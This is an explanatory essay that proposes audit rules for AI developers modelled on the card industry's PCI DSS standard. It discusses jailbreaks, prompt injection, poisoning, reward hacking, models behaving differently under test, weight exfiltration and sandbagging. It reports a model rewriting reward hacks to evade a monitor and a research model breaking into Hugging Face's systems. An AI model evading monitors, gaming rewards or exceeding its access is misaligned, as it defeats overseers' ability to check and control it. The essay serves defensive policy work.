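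Developers have no reliable way to stop a model from obeying planted instructions, but a rule can instead require that a model that has read a stranger's text be unable to send out private files. Ordinary software can enforce that restriction, and an assessor can inspect the permissions. This rule meets all three conditions even though prompt injection itself doesn't.

It also makes the product less useful, because people want an email assistant to read strangers' messages and act on them. Developers will be tempted to have the user approve each risky action instead. Agents' confident explanations can mislead people into approving harmful actions, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues list as a separate danger. David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a use that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

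### Jailbreaks, poisoning and theft

A jailbreak occurs when a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The developer can't solve this by reducing the model's privileges, because the answer itself may be harmful, as with instructions for a weapon. Researchers know in general why jailbreaks work, but not which ones will work on a new model.

Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences, including further training, filters on questions and answers, and banning abusive users, but none is guaranteed to work. Filters can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers didn't foresee. They wrote in March 2025, and developers have since improved their models, but they also cite a theoretical result that doesn't depend on the model. If a model has any chance of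 behaving in some unwanted way, there is a prompt that will bring the behaviour out. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore always leaves the model open to attack.

An assessor can see that a developer has installed a filter, but has to attack it to find out how good it is. Vassilev and colleagues think such testing is worthwhile because it can make a successful attack take more effort than many attackers are willing or able to put in. They add that testing may not be enough for models with dangerous abilities.

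Data poisoning is partly preventable. A large training set is often a list of links to other people's servers, so its contents can change after someone has checked them. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of each file when checking it and reject any file that no longer matches. This meets all three conditions: the developer understands the weakness, the fingerprint reliably reveals a change, and an assessor can confirm that the developer compares the fingerprints.

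Fingerprints do not help if the poisoning happened before they were taken. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoned behaviour can survive later safety training and stay dormant until an attacker triggers it, and that in theory someone could plant a flaw that no test would detect. They find some encouraging work on training methods with mathematical guarantees against poisoning, but researchers have yet to extend these methods to very large models. For now a developer can trace its data, remove suspicious examples and limit its reliance on unknown sources, but it cannot show that the result is free of poisoning.

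Weight theft looks much more like the theft of card data, since the thief wants to copy a file. The countermeasures are familiar from PCI DSS, and an assessor can check them in the settings and logs. How reliable they are depends on the thief. Good access controls may stop a criminal gang or a single dishonest employee, but few people would promise that they can stop a determined intelligence service. A rule should therefore name the attackers that the controls are meant to stop, as the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to do.

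Model extraction reaches a similar end without a break-in. The attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. NIST's index includes this attack only for predictive AI, such as systems that classify images, but OWASP's 2026 list counts the cloning of language models among the consequences of unbounded consumption. That term describes an application that lets people use a model without adequate limits. Quotas make extraction slower and more expensive but can't prevent it, because the attacker is collecting the same answers that the developer sells. Extraction harms the developer's business more directly than it harms the public, so a safety rule should focus mostly on whether the imitation has dangerous abilities and lacks the original's safeguards.

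### Failures without an attacker

Some failures involve no attacker. A model may earn its reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, or behave well only while it is being tested. Existing lists differ on whether they include such failures. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Sotiropoulos and colleagues end their list with "Rogue Agents", which covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. OWASP's 2026 list includes misinformation, which can come from a model's ordinary mistakes, and excessive agency, which covers damage from ambiguous outputs as well as manipulated ones.

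A good argument for a single list is that an engineer can restrict an agent's permissions without knowing whether a stranger will deceive it, it will misread its task, or it has learned a bad habit in training. The PCI Security Standards Council likewise wants companies' incident plans to cover outsiders who subvert an AI system, staff who misuse it, and a system that acts as a malicious insider.

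Attacks by outsiders and failures in the model's own behaviour need different tests and are the responsibility of different people. To test a defence against attackers, a developer hires people to attack it, and the result is more informative the more skilled they are. Their skill doesn't help much if the model can tell it is being tested. The developer has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, or make the two so alike that the model can't tell them apart. Security staff can keep outsiders out, but reward hacking starts with whoever designed the reward, perhaps months before there is anything for an outsider to attack.

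A list of hazards separate from the list of attacks seems better, with shared controls where the two overlap. If "rogue agents" is the tenth item on a list of attacks, a company is likely to assign it to the security team, who will look for an intruder.

The three conditions apply to hazards as well. Reward hacking by editing the tests meets them easily, since an assessor can verify that the model has no permission to change the tests. Loopholes that nobody has thought of do not meet them. A model behaving differently when it is being tested fits them worst, because this hazard has no reliable countermeasure and good test results may be a symptom of it.

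### Two meanings of "addressed"

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, but no comparable fix exists for jailbreaks. If an AI rule required developers to prevent jailbreaks anyway, every developer would be in breach, and assessors would presumably start accepting whatever defences developers had. If the rule left out such attacks, it would cover mostly the ones that are easy to prevent.

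The rule therefore needs two grades of requirement. To *prevent* a failure, the developer uses a known technique that reliably rules it out. To *limit* a failure, the developer measures how often it happens, restricts the damage and discloses the remaining risk. Many dangers include some failures that developers can prevent and others that they can only limit.

| Danger | What the developer must prevent | What the developer must measure, limit and disclose |
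|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A model uses powers that the author of the text it is reading shouldn't have | A model follows planted instructions within its remaining powers |
| Jailbreaks | Nothing yet | A user obtains forbidden help |
| Data poisoning | Someone changes the data after the developer has checked it | The data contained poison from the start |
| Weight theft | A criminal or a single employee copies the weights | A well-funded state copies them |
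| Model extraction | Nothing yet | Someone trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Reward hacking | A model edits the tests that score it | A model exploits an unforeseen loophole |
| Different behaviour under test | Nothing yet | A model behaves worse in real work than in tests |

Developers would have a reason to put everything under *limit*, so whoever maintains the list should assign the grades. An entry should move up to *prevent* when a reliable technique appears and back down if that technique fails, as happens with encryption methods when someone breaks them.

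The *limit* grade is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Vassilev and colleagues complain that researchers test defences under such different assumptions that their results routinely can't be compared. A claim that a filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks means little unless the developer also reports who tried to break it, for how long, and whether they knew how it worked. The testers should know, because a serious attacker will find out. The developer can publish the result and how much effort went into the testing, but give the successful attacks only to the assessor and the regulator, since publishing them would help other attackers.

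Disclosure alone isn't enough either, because a developer could measure a high failure rate, publish it and still release the model. For the worst harms, the grade has to include a duty to withhold any access that makes them possible.

### Does a list draw attention away from everything else?

Engineers have limited time and know from a list which work an assessor will check, so a company that has to test for seven named dangers may stop looking for others. The words "including but not limited to" in 6.2.4 do little to prevent this, since the assessor verifies that programmers address the attacks "as specified in this requirement". The people paid to look for a listed danger may also miss it, as the card industry's scanners have done.

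A list of attacks can include only what somebody has already seen or imagined. This limitation is more serious for AI than for payments. Thieves want card data and have fairly stable ways of getting it, whereas a new model may have an ability, or a way of failing, that no earlier model had.

Without a list, developers are likely to work on the dangers that embarrass them or annoy customers, rather than spread their attention evenly. Manufacturers neglected SQL injection for two decades even though it was well known, so leaving engineers to decide what mattered did not work especially well in that case. Listed attacks with a known remedy also take little time to address. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, are no harder to write than unsafe ones once a programmer is used to them.

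The objection does affect how to write the list. It should be short, and it should name broad classes of attack, because a list of particular jailbreaks would fail for the same reason as a filter that blocks particular phrases. It should have an equivalent of 6.3.1, so that a developer has to act on a new danger without waiting for a committee to meet. Some of the testing should leave testers free to look for anything harmful that isn't on the list. A developer could still do this badly, but an assessor could at least ask what the testers tried and what they found.

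### A draft clause

The developer must define and use engineering methods against every attack and every hazard in the two annexes. The body that maintains the annexes must review them every three months and give each entry one of these grades:

- *Prevent:* The developer must use a recognised countermeasure wherever the failure could occur.
- *Limit:* The developer must measure how often the failure occurs, restrict the harm with controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, and disclose the remaining risk before release. Testers who know the defences must carry out the measurement for attacks. For hazards, it must include samples of real work.

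If a failure could still cause catastrophic harm, the developer must withhold the access that makes the harm possible.

The developer must monitor recognised sources and its own incidents for new attacks and hazards, and rank each by risk. It must treat any high-risk attack or hazard as a *limit* entry at once and report it to the body that maintains the annexes. It must also reserve part of its testing for dangers that are not in the annexes.

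*Objective:* No failure occurs that a known technique would have prevented, and the developer has measured, restricted and disclosed the risk from the others.

*Testing procedure:*

1. For each *prevent* entry, examine the code, settings and logs at a sample of places where the failure could occur, and confirm that the countermeasure is in use. Written procedures and interviews are not sufficient.
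2. For a sample of *limit* entries, repeat part of the measurement with testers whom the developer did not choose, and compare the results with those the developer disclosed.
3. Give a tester the same tools and permissions as one of the developer's AI agents, in a safe copy of its environment. Record the worst thing the tester can do, and compare it with the limits the developer described.
4. Compare the developer's risk rankings with recognised sources and its own incident records. Ask for the reasons behind any ranking that is lower than those suggest.
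5. Examine the results of the open-ended testing. If it found nothing new in the past year, find out how much time the testers had and what they tried.

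## What counts as evidence that a practice was followed

An assessor usually arrives months after the programmers have finished, and has to work out from whatever the company can still show whether, for example, anyone reviewed the new refund page. PCI SSC gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, screenshots, configuration files and logs; observe a person doing a task or a system responding to input; and interview staff to learn whether and how people carry out an activity and whether they understand it.

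None of these methods is reliable alone. A document may describe a practice that everyone ignores, people take more care while an assessor is watching, and an interviewee may have rehearsed. It helps to combine them. For example, an assessor can ask a reviewer to describe a recent review, then check that description against the company's records.

### From scope to report

The assessor confirms which systems the assessment covers, tests them against the requirements, and records the tests and findings in a detailed report on compliance. The company submits this report with a short attestation of compliance. If something failed, the company fixes it and the assessor tests it again. A control the company plans to install next month counts as missing.

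*The New Approach To Reporting*, by Cumberland and Holloway, two of the Council's directors, lists four categories of evidence: documents, interviews, observations and data from systems. The assessor explains each finding in a single written answer and identifies the evidence behind each test. *Seismic Change or a Mere Ripple* (Cumberland and Young, 2022) adds that the assessor's firm or the company must keep this evidence for three years and give it to the Council on request, so someone else can check the assessor's work. An AI rule should probably set a longer period, because people may still be using a model, or models built from it, more than three years after it was trained.

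An assessor can mark a requirement as in place, not in place, not applicable or not tested. "Not applicable" means that the assessor has confirmed the requirement doesn't apply. "Not tested" means that nobody checked, which makes the whole assessment a partial one, according to Security Boulevard's *Which Businesses Are Required to Submit a PCI ROC* (2026). Cumberland and Holloway consider "not tested" misused when a company asks for it while still fixing a problem. An AI developer might be tempted to exclude a model with awkward results in the same way, so the assessment report should state what the assessor left out and at whose request.

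When version 4.0 appeared, the report also had a finding called "in place with remediation", for lapses such as late patches or a missed quarterly scan. An AI rule could use a similar finding, because a plain pass would hide a lapse that the developer corrected only after it had affected a model.

PCI SSC accepts that a company may want to keep the full report secret. It doesn't regard the attestation as sensitive, and expects payment suppliers to share theirs with customers.

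### Exists, followed, worked

If a company's written policy says that a colleague must review every change, the policy is evidence that a review procedure exists. A signed review of last Tuesday's change is evidence that people followed the procedure at least once. Neither is evidence that the reviewer would have noticed a dangerous mistake.

Most of the testing procedures under Requirement 6.2 stop at one of the first two grades of evidence, and none reaches the last.

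| Testing procedure | What the assessor does | Exists | Followed | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1, secure development | Reads the development procedures | Yes | No | No |
| 6.2.2.a, training | Reads the development procedures | Yes | No | No |
| 6.2.2.b, training | Examines training records and interviews programmers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6.2.3.a, code review | Reads the procedures and interviews those responsible | Yes | No | No |
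| 6.2.3.b, code review | Examines evidence of actual changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6.2.3.1.a, manual review | Reads the procedures and interviews those responsible | Yes | No | No |
| 6.2.3.1.b, manual review | Examines evidence of actual changes and interviews staff | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6.2.4, common attacks | Reads the procedures and interviews programmers | Yes | On the programmers' word | No |

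None of these testing procedures requires the assessor to observe anything. A company could pass Requirement 6.2.1 with an excellent written procedure that its programmers have never read. Requirement 6.1.1 partly closes this gap by requiring that the procedures be in use, but the assessor checks that through documents and interviews too. Other parts of PCI DSS, such as the vulnerability scans under Requirement 11, produce some evidence of results.

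Under 6.2, a company has to show that a practice worked only if it uses the customized approach. A company that replaces code review with something better must prove that the replacement works, but one that keeps ordinary code review never has to prove that its reviewers find anything. The card industry can defend this difference because code review has a long record and an unfamiliar substitute has none. Hardly any AI safety practice has such a record, so an AI rule should require every developer to provide evidence that its practices work.

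Such evidence can be collected. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described testing part of the system that monitors training for reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of realistic examples of reward hacks often enough to rate them as a severe problem. Anthropic then had the model rewrite examples that the monitor caught reliably. No rewritten hack escaped the severe rating when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to ten rounds of rewriting and could see the monitor's reasoning.

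Anthropic provided less evidence about the checks it runs on training environments before training starts. It reported that the checks had found numerous faults and missed some, but it hadn't measured how effective they were. An assessor can't tell much from the number of faults found without knowing roughly how many there were in total.

### How many changes should an assessor check?

An assessor may check a sample when there are too many items to check them all, but the company must still apply each requirement to everything it covers. PCI SSC requires the assessor to choose the sample without the company's influence, include every variant, pick different items each year and explain the sample's size. The sample can be smaller if the company handles every item through the same standard process. In most cases it must include more than one item, but PCI SSC sets no other minimum. PCI SSC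 encourages assessors to check everything when software can do it quickly.

Suppose a company made several thousand changes last year and 5% of them went unreviewed. A randomly chosen change has a 95% chance of having been reviewed, so the chance that 25 of them all were is 0.95^25, or about 28%. The assessor therefore finds at least one unreviewed change with probability

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%.

If a share *p* of changes went unreviewed, a sample of *n* changes includes at least one unreviewed change with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of including one, *n* has to be roughly 3/*p*.

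| Share of changes unreviewed | Chance that a sample of 25 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

A clean sample is only limited evidence that a practice was followed. If an assessor checks 25 changes and finds that all were reviewed, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of all changes went unreviewed.

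The calculation also holds only if the assessor recognises every lapse. If half of the unreviewed 5% of changes have a false approval that the assessor believes, the chance of finding an unreviewed change in a sample of 25 falls from 72% to 47%. And if a programmer made a change outside the official system, it isn't on the list the assessor samples from, so the assessor won't find it however large the sample is.

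### Why samples fail for large training runs

A frontier developer might carry out only eight very large training runs in a year. If one of them skipped its safety review, an assessor who examines two at random has a 25% chance of picking it. Examining seven raises the chance to only 87.5%, so an assessor who wants at least a 95% chance has to examine all eight.

The percentage of lapses is also not useful for an AI developer with only a few training runs, though a 1% rate fairly describes how careful a company is when it makes thousands of small changes. If a developer reviews seven of eight runs properly and the eighth produces its most dangerous model, the seven good reviews don't make up for the missing one. They also provide little information about the eighth run, since each run may use different data, rewards and environments. PCI SSC requires a sample to include every variant, so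 if every run counts as a variant, the sample must include every run.

The assessor can still sample within a run, which may involve millions of episodes (single attempts by the model at a task). In one real case, described in Anthropic's risk update, a technical error gave reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Reward code with this access may penalise the model for writing down a bad intention and so train it to leave such intentions out, in which case developers would learn less from reading the reasoning. The error was confined to three kinds of task, including office work, and had also affected the training of two earlier models.

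Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the error. The formula supports that estimate, giving a chance above 99.9%. But the inspector would have had to know that reward code shouldn't receive the reasoning, and before a first run there may be no representative sample to inspect.

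An earlier error of the same type affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. An assessor checking 100 samples would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it, and would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Redwood Research thinks the error could still have influenced the model, because it came near the end of training, and suggests aiming some inspections at such influential stages. It also proposes an automated test in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode, reruns the reward code and checks whether the score changes. A computer can repeat this across a whole training run, so the assessor hardly needs to rely on happening to pick an affected sample.

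### What records could an AI company produce?

A developer's computers create many records as a by-product of ordinary work. The ratings below are rough and would vary between companies.

| Record | Completeness | Resistance to tampering | Need for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change history of code | Good for the main codebase, poor for researchers' private scripts | Good if few people can rewrite it | High, because it reveals methods |
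| Run configurations | Good if the software that starts a run saves them automatically | Medium | High, because they reveal how to train the model |
| Data records | Poor to medium; they may name sources and filters without tracing each example | Medium; digital fingerprints reveal later changes | High, especially for private data |
| Evaluation transcripts | Medium; staff may discard failed or abandoned tests | Medium | Very high where the test concerns weapons or hacking |
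| Approvals | Good for formal decisions, poor for those made in conversation | Poor to medium; a manager can sign without reading | Medium |
| Incident logs | Poor; somebody has to notice the incident and report it | Poor; the writer may have reason to play it down | High, because they reveal weaknesses |

Incident logs are the most worrying kind of evidence, because an empty log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. An assessor can compare the log with the alerts from monitoring systems and ask what happened after each alert.

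Fingerprints can make it harder to alter records without detection. Each new entry in a log can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing one entry changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it. An assessor who stored the latest fingerprint in June can detect in December that someone has since edited an entry from March. But this method can't detect an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or an event that nobody recorded.

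Comparing records that different people made for different purposes is probably the best protection against false or missing entries. A manager who backdates an approval would also have to alter the record of when the training run began, and perhaps the record of which chips it used. PCI SSC's testing procedures include a simple version of this comparison under Requirement 6.3.2, where the assessor checks a company's inventory of software components against the software's documentation.

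### What a safety case adds

A developer can have good records of every required practice and still overlook a danger that none of those practices addresses. In a safety case, the developer breaks its claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is sufficient.

Suppose a developer claims that a new model won't copy its own weights out of the company when staff use it. The developer might argue that the model isn't capable of this, that it shows no tendency to try, and that the network would block the transfer anyway. The evidence might be a set of hacking tests, weeks of monitored use and an attempted transfer by a hired expert. An assessor would then check, for example, whether the model performed badly on the hacking tests on purpose, or whether the network limit fails to cover some of the machines that hold the weights.

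A checklist auditor asks every company the same questions and records the answers. The assessor of a safety case has to judge whether the argument holds, which takes more expertise and makes companies harder to compare. A persuasive writer can also make a weak case look strong. But a safety case can cover a danger that the checklist's writers did not foresee, and it shows how much depends on each practice.

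The chain-of-thought error illustrates that last advantage. A checklist would record only whether the developer reviewed its reward code properly. In a safety case, the error would be very serious if the developer's argument relied on reading the model's reasoning, and less serious if the argument rested on other evidence. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on that reasoning.

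*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases are already used for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and that established practice includes assessing how confident people can be in the argument and maintaining the argument throughout the system's life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that methods from aviation and nuclear power transfer badly to AI because they depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's behaviour varies with its instructions and its risks change with further training.

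*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes comparative arguments in its catalogue of argument types. Anthropic used one in its risk update, reasoning that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own because earlier models trained in a similar way had shown no sign of them. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the model's abilities had increased more than usual since its predecessor. An assessor could test that reasoning but could hardly reduce it to a yes or no.

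A rule about practices can use both checklist audits and safety cases. Audit findings can serve as evidence in a safety case, and an argument that cites code review is weak unless someone has checked that the reviews took place.

### How far can a reader rely on the audit?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels require more access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send a model questions and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds part of the model's internals, and white-box access includes all of them.

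| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
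| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; all training data; a right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
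| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

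On this scale, an assessor who accepts programmers' word under 6.2.4 is working at roughly AAL-1. Examining actual changes, as under 6.2.3.b, is closer to AAL-2. Planting mistakes or repeating a developer's measurements would also need roughly AAL-2 access. None of these methods would reveal a training run that the developer hid. To detect one, an auditor needs a full account of what the company's chips were doing, which belongs to AAL-3. Premise 4 of the argument for a card-style rule, that an independent party can check the evidence, therefore looks reasonable for honest or careless developers, but much less so for those that set out to deceive.

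An audit of a frontier model also goes out of date faster than an audit of a shop. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. They also say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Without this rule, a developer could improve its result by withholding its worst records.

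### AI as the assessor's tool

Assessors of AI companies will need AI to get through this much material. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows assessors to use AI to read documents, source code, configurations and logs, prepare working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for reports. But it describes AI as "a tool, not an assessor" and says AI should not decide whether a company complies, interpret complex requirements, carry out inspections or authorise the release of a report. A qualified person must check the AI's output, and the lead assessor and the assessor's firm remain responsible for any mistakes.

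Assessors should also get the client's consent before using AI on its data. When a client uses its own AI tools to monitor its compliance, assessors can't rely on the tools' findings and must do their own sampling, examination and interviews.

That last restriction would matter a lot at a frontier developer, where the company's own model may have written the code, reviewed it and summarised the reviews. As with code review, a model shouldn't check its own work, and the developer may refuse to give a rival's model access. An assessor could instead run a model with published weights on the developer's premises, though it would be somewhat weaker.

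Having AI read every change removes the risk that a sample misses the bad ones, but the model may still fail to recognise a certain kind of fault and so may miss every example of it. The assessor therefore has to test the tool with planted faults, as with human reviewers, and read some of the changes it passed as harmless.

### An audit of reward-code review, from request to finding

The draft clause on independent review requires someone who did not write the reward code to review it before a training run uses it. The rule could also require the reviewer to look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and to check whether the code has access to information it shouldn't have.

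In a hypothetical assessment, the assessor asks a developer for its written procedure, the year's changes to reward code, the review records and the configurations of its six large training runs. The company supplies a list of 1,840 changes. Its written procedure is clear and covers everything in the rule, but that shows only that a procedure exists.

Next, the assessor checks whether the list is complete. Each run configuration contains a fingerprint of every piece of code that the run loaded. The assessor compares these fingerprints with the list and finds 31 pieces of reward code that are not on it and that nobody had reviewed. They were missing because researchers had loaded them from their personal folders.

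A short program then compares the author, reviewer, approval time and start of training for all 1,840 listed changes. It finds 22 approvals dated after training began. A random sample of 25 changes from the company's list would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing all 22, and it could not have included the 31 changes that weren't on the list.

To learn what the reviews were like, the assessor has an AI model read all the reward code, examines whatever it flags, and reads 60 other changes in full. The assessor also watches a review and interviews a dozen reviewers. Several say they check whether the code runs correctly, and that nobody told them to check what information it could access.

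The assessor can now test whether the reviews work. The assessor plants 20 faults among ordinary changes in a copy of the system, so that nothing reaches a real training run. The reviewers find 13. With so few faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, but the seven they missed include all four that exposed the chain of thought. The assessor then runs Redwood Research's automated test on recorded episodes and finds three pieces of reward code whose scores change when only the reasoning changes.

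Before the report is final, the company may correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It shows that five of the 22 late approvals were in fact on time, and that a server had recorded the wrong hour. The assessor accepts this and writes:

*Finding: not in place. Of 1,871 pieces of reward code and changes to it, 48 entered training without a prior independent review. Reviewers found 13 of 20 planted faults and none of the four that exposed the model's reasoning. Three pieces of reward code in use had that fault. The assessor examined all six large runs and did not look for undisclosed ones.*

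The board and the regulator receive the full report. The public receives a summary without the code or the details of the faults.

In a card assessment, the company would review the unreviewed code, correct it and ask the assessor to test again. An AI developer can do that too, but the faulty rewards have already shaped a model. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far its error had affected the reasoning of the finished Mythos Preview. The assessor therefore has to trace which models were trained with the faulty code and which later models were built from them. The finding should stay open for each model until the developer has retrained it or measured the effect.

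## Assessors, self-assessment and government examiners

An assessor needs enough skill to find a fault in reward code and enough independence to report it. The card industry tries to secure both by approving assessors in advance, but it lets most merchants assess their own compliance.

### Who checks a merchant

A large merchant usually hires a qualified security assessor, who tests its systems and writes the report on compliance. The Council approves both the assessor and the firm they work for. Some companies instead use an internal security assessor, an employee who has taken the Council's training.

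An approved scanning vendor has a narrower job. At least once every three months, it uses automated tools to scan a company's internet-facing systems from outside, and the company passes if the scan finds no serious known vulnerabilities.

Most merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, which an executive signs. The questionnaire is short for merchants that send customers to a payment company's page to pay, but it covers nearly the whole standard for merchants that store card numbers.

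Each card brand decides who must do what, mainly by the number of transactions. Visa's levels are typical:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | What the merchant normally provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | A yearly report on compliance and quarterly scans |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | A yearly questionnaire and quarterly scans |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | A yearly questionnaire and quarterly scans |
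| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total | Whatever its acquirer asks for, usually a questionnaire |

Visa can also move a merchant to level 1 after a breach, however small the merchant is.

Transaction volume is a sensible measure for card payments, because a thief can steal more card numbers from a supermarket chain than from a corner shop. The number of customers would be a poor measure for AI, since the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no customers. An AI rule should decide which developers need an outside examiner by what their models can do, or by the computing power used to build them.

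### How the Council controls its assessors

A firm that wants to assess merchants must sign an agreement with the Council, carry insurance, pay fees and show experience in security work. Its assessors need experience and recognised professional certificates, and they must pass the Council's exam and requalify every year. A firm may not assess a company that it controls or has invested in, and its report must disclose any of its own security products that the client uses.

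The Council's quality team then reviews samples of each firm's reports and collects feedback from clients. If the work is poor, the Council can put the firm into remediation, a period of supervised improvement marked on the public list of assessors. It can also revoke the firm's qualification, which ends its business in card assessments.

These checks are probably better at catching sloppy writing than missed weaknesses. A reviewer can notice when a report contradicts itself or an assessor has pasted the same paragraph into forty findings. But a report can read just as well when the network was badly tested, and only someone who repeats the tests can tell the difference. Client feedback is also flawed, because the clients most likely to complain are those whose assessors were strict.

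### When the client chooses and pays

A merchant chooses and pays its assessor, and can hire a different one the next year. Many assessors also sell security products and advice, so an assessor that reports a harsh finding can lose more than the assessment fee. These incentives can skew assessments without anyone lying, because an assessor can decide doubtful cases in a good customer's favor.

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine assessor firms to explain how they worked. It asked how often they had declined to declare a client compliant, how much say clients had over the scope of an assessment, how they handled conflicts of interest, and what else they sold to the same clients. The commission does not appear to have published a study of the answers.

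Lawsuits have also done little to settle what an assessor owes the banks that rely on its report. Thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, and in March 2014 two banks sued both Target and the security firm Trustwave, which they described as Target's assessor. They soon withdrew the suit. Merrick Bank had earlier sued Savvis, the firm that certified a card processor called CardSystems before a large theft in 2005. Neither case appears to have produced a verdict on the question. An assessor's contract is with the merchant, so a bank has to persuade a court that the assessor also had a duty to outsiders.

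Better evidence on who should choose and pay assessors comes from a pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. It covered several hundred industrial plants that had to hire private environmental auditors. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

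The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than AI safety. Still, the change in incentives made the same profession far more honest, and nothing in the card industry's system for approving assessors serves the same purpose.

### What self-attestation is worth

Self-attestation costs much less, and an honest company learns something by filling in the form. But Mitch and colleagues point to American health-privacy and defence-contractor rules, under which companies largely vouched for their own compliance and later audits found widespread failings.

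The US health department reported in 2020 that only about one in seven of the health-care organisations it had audited had substantially met their duty to analyse the risks to patients' electronic records. All other protections are supposed to build on that analysis. The Pentagon, which for years accepted contractors' word, has since begun to require outside certification for many contracts that involve sensitive information.

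The federal government also tried self-attestation for software through the 2022 memorandum on secure software development. In March 2024 CISA published the final form for suppliers' executives to sign. It covered practices such as keeping development systems separate and checking code for vulnerabilities. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memorandum and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form. Extending this scheme to AI developers would therefore mean reviving it first.

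A signed statement from a frontier developer would probably be more reliable than one from a small clinic, because the developer has the staff to check whether it is true. But the developer also has more to gain from interpreting the question generously. An executive could sign "we review reward code before training" in good faith without knowing that some of the code skips review. Self-attestation seems acceptable as a first step that makes a named person responsible, as long as someone later checks the claim.

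### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, began working inside Anthropic. They use company equipment and have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

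Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The arrangement lets outsiders see the material and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

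*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR is funded by donations. This removes the fee, which is the most obvious pressure on a payment-card assessor, but an evaluator that can't do its job without access still depends on the company that grants it.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The two are similar in where the examiners work and how much they see. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

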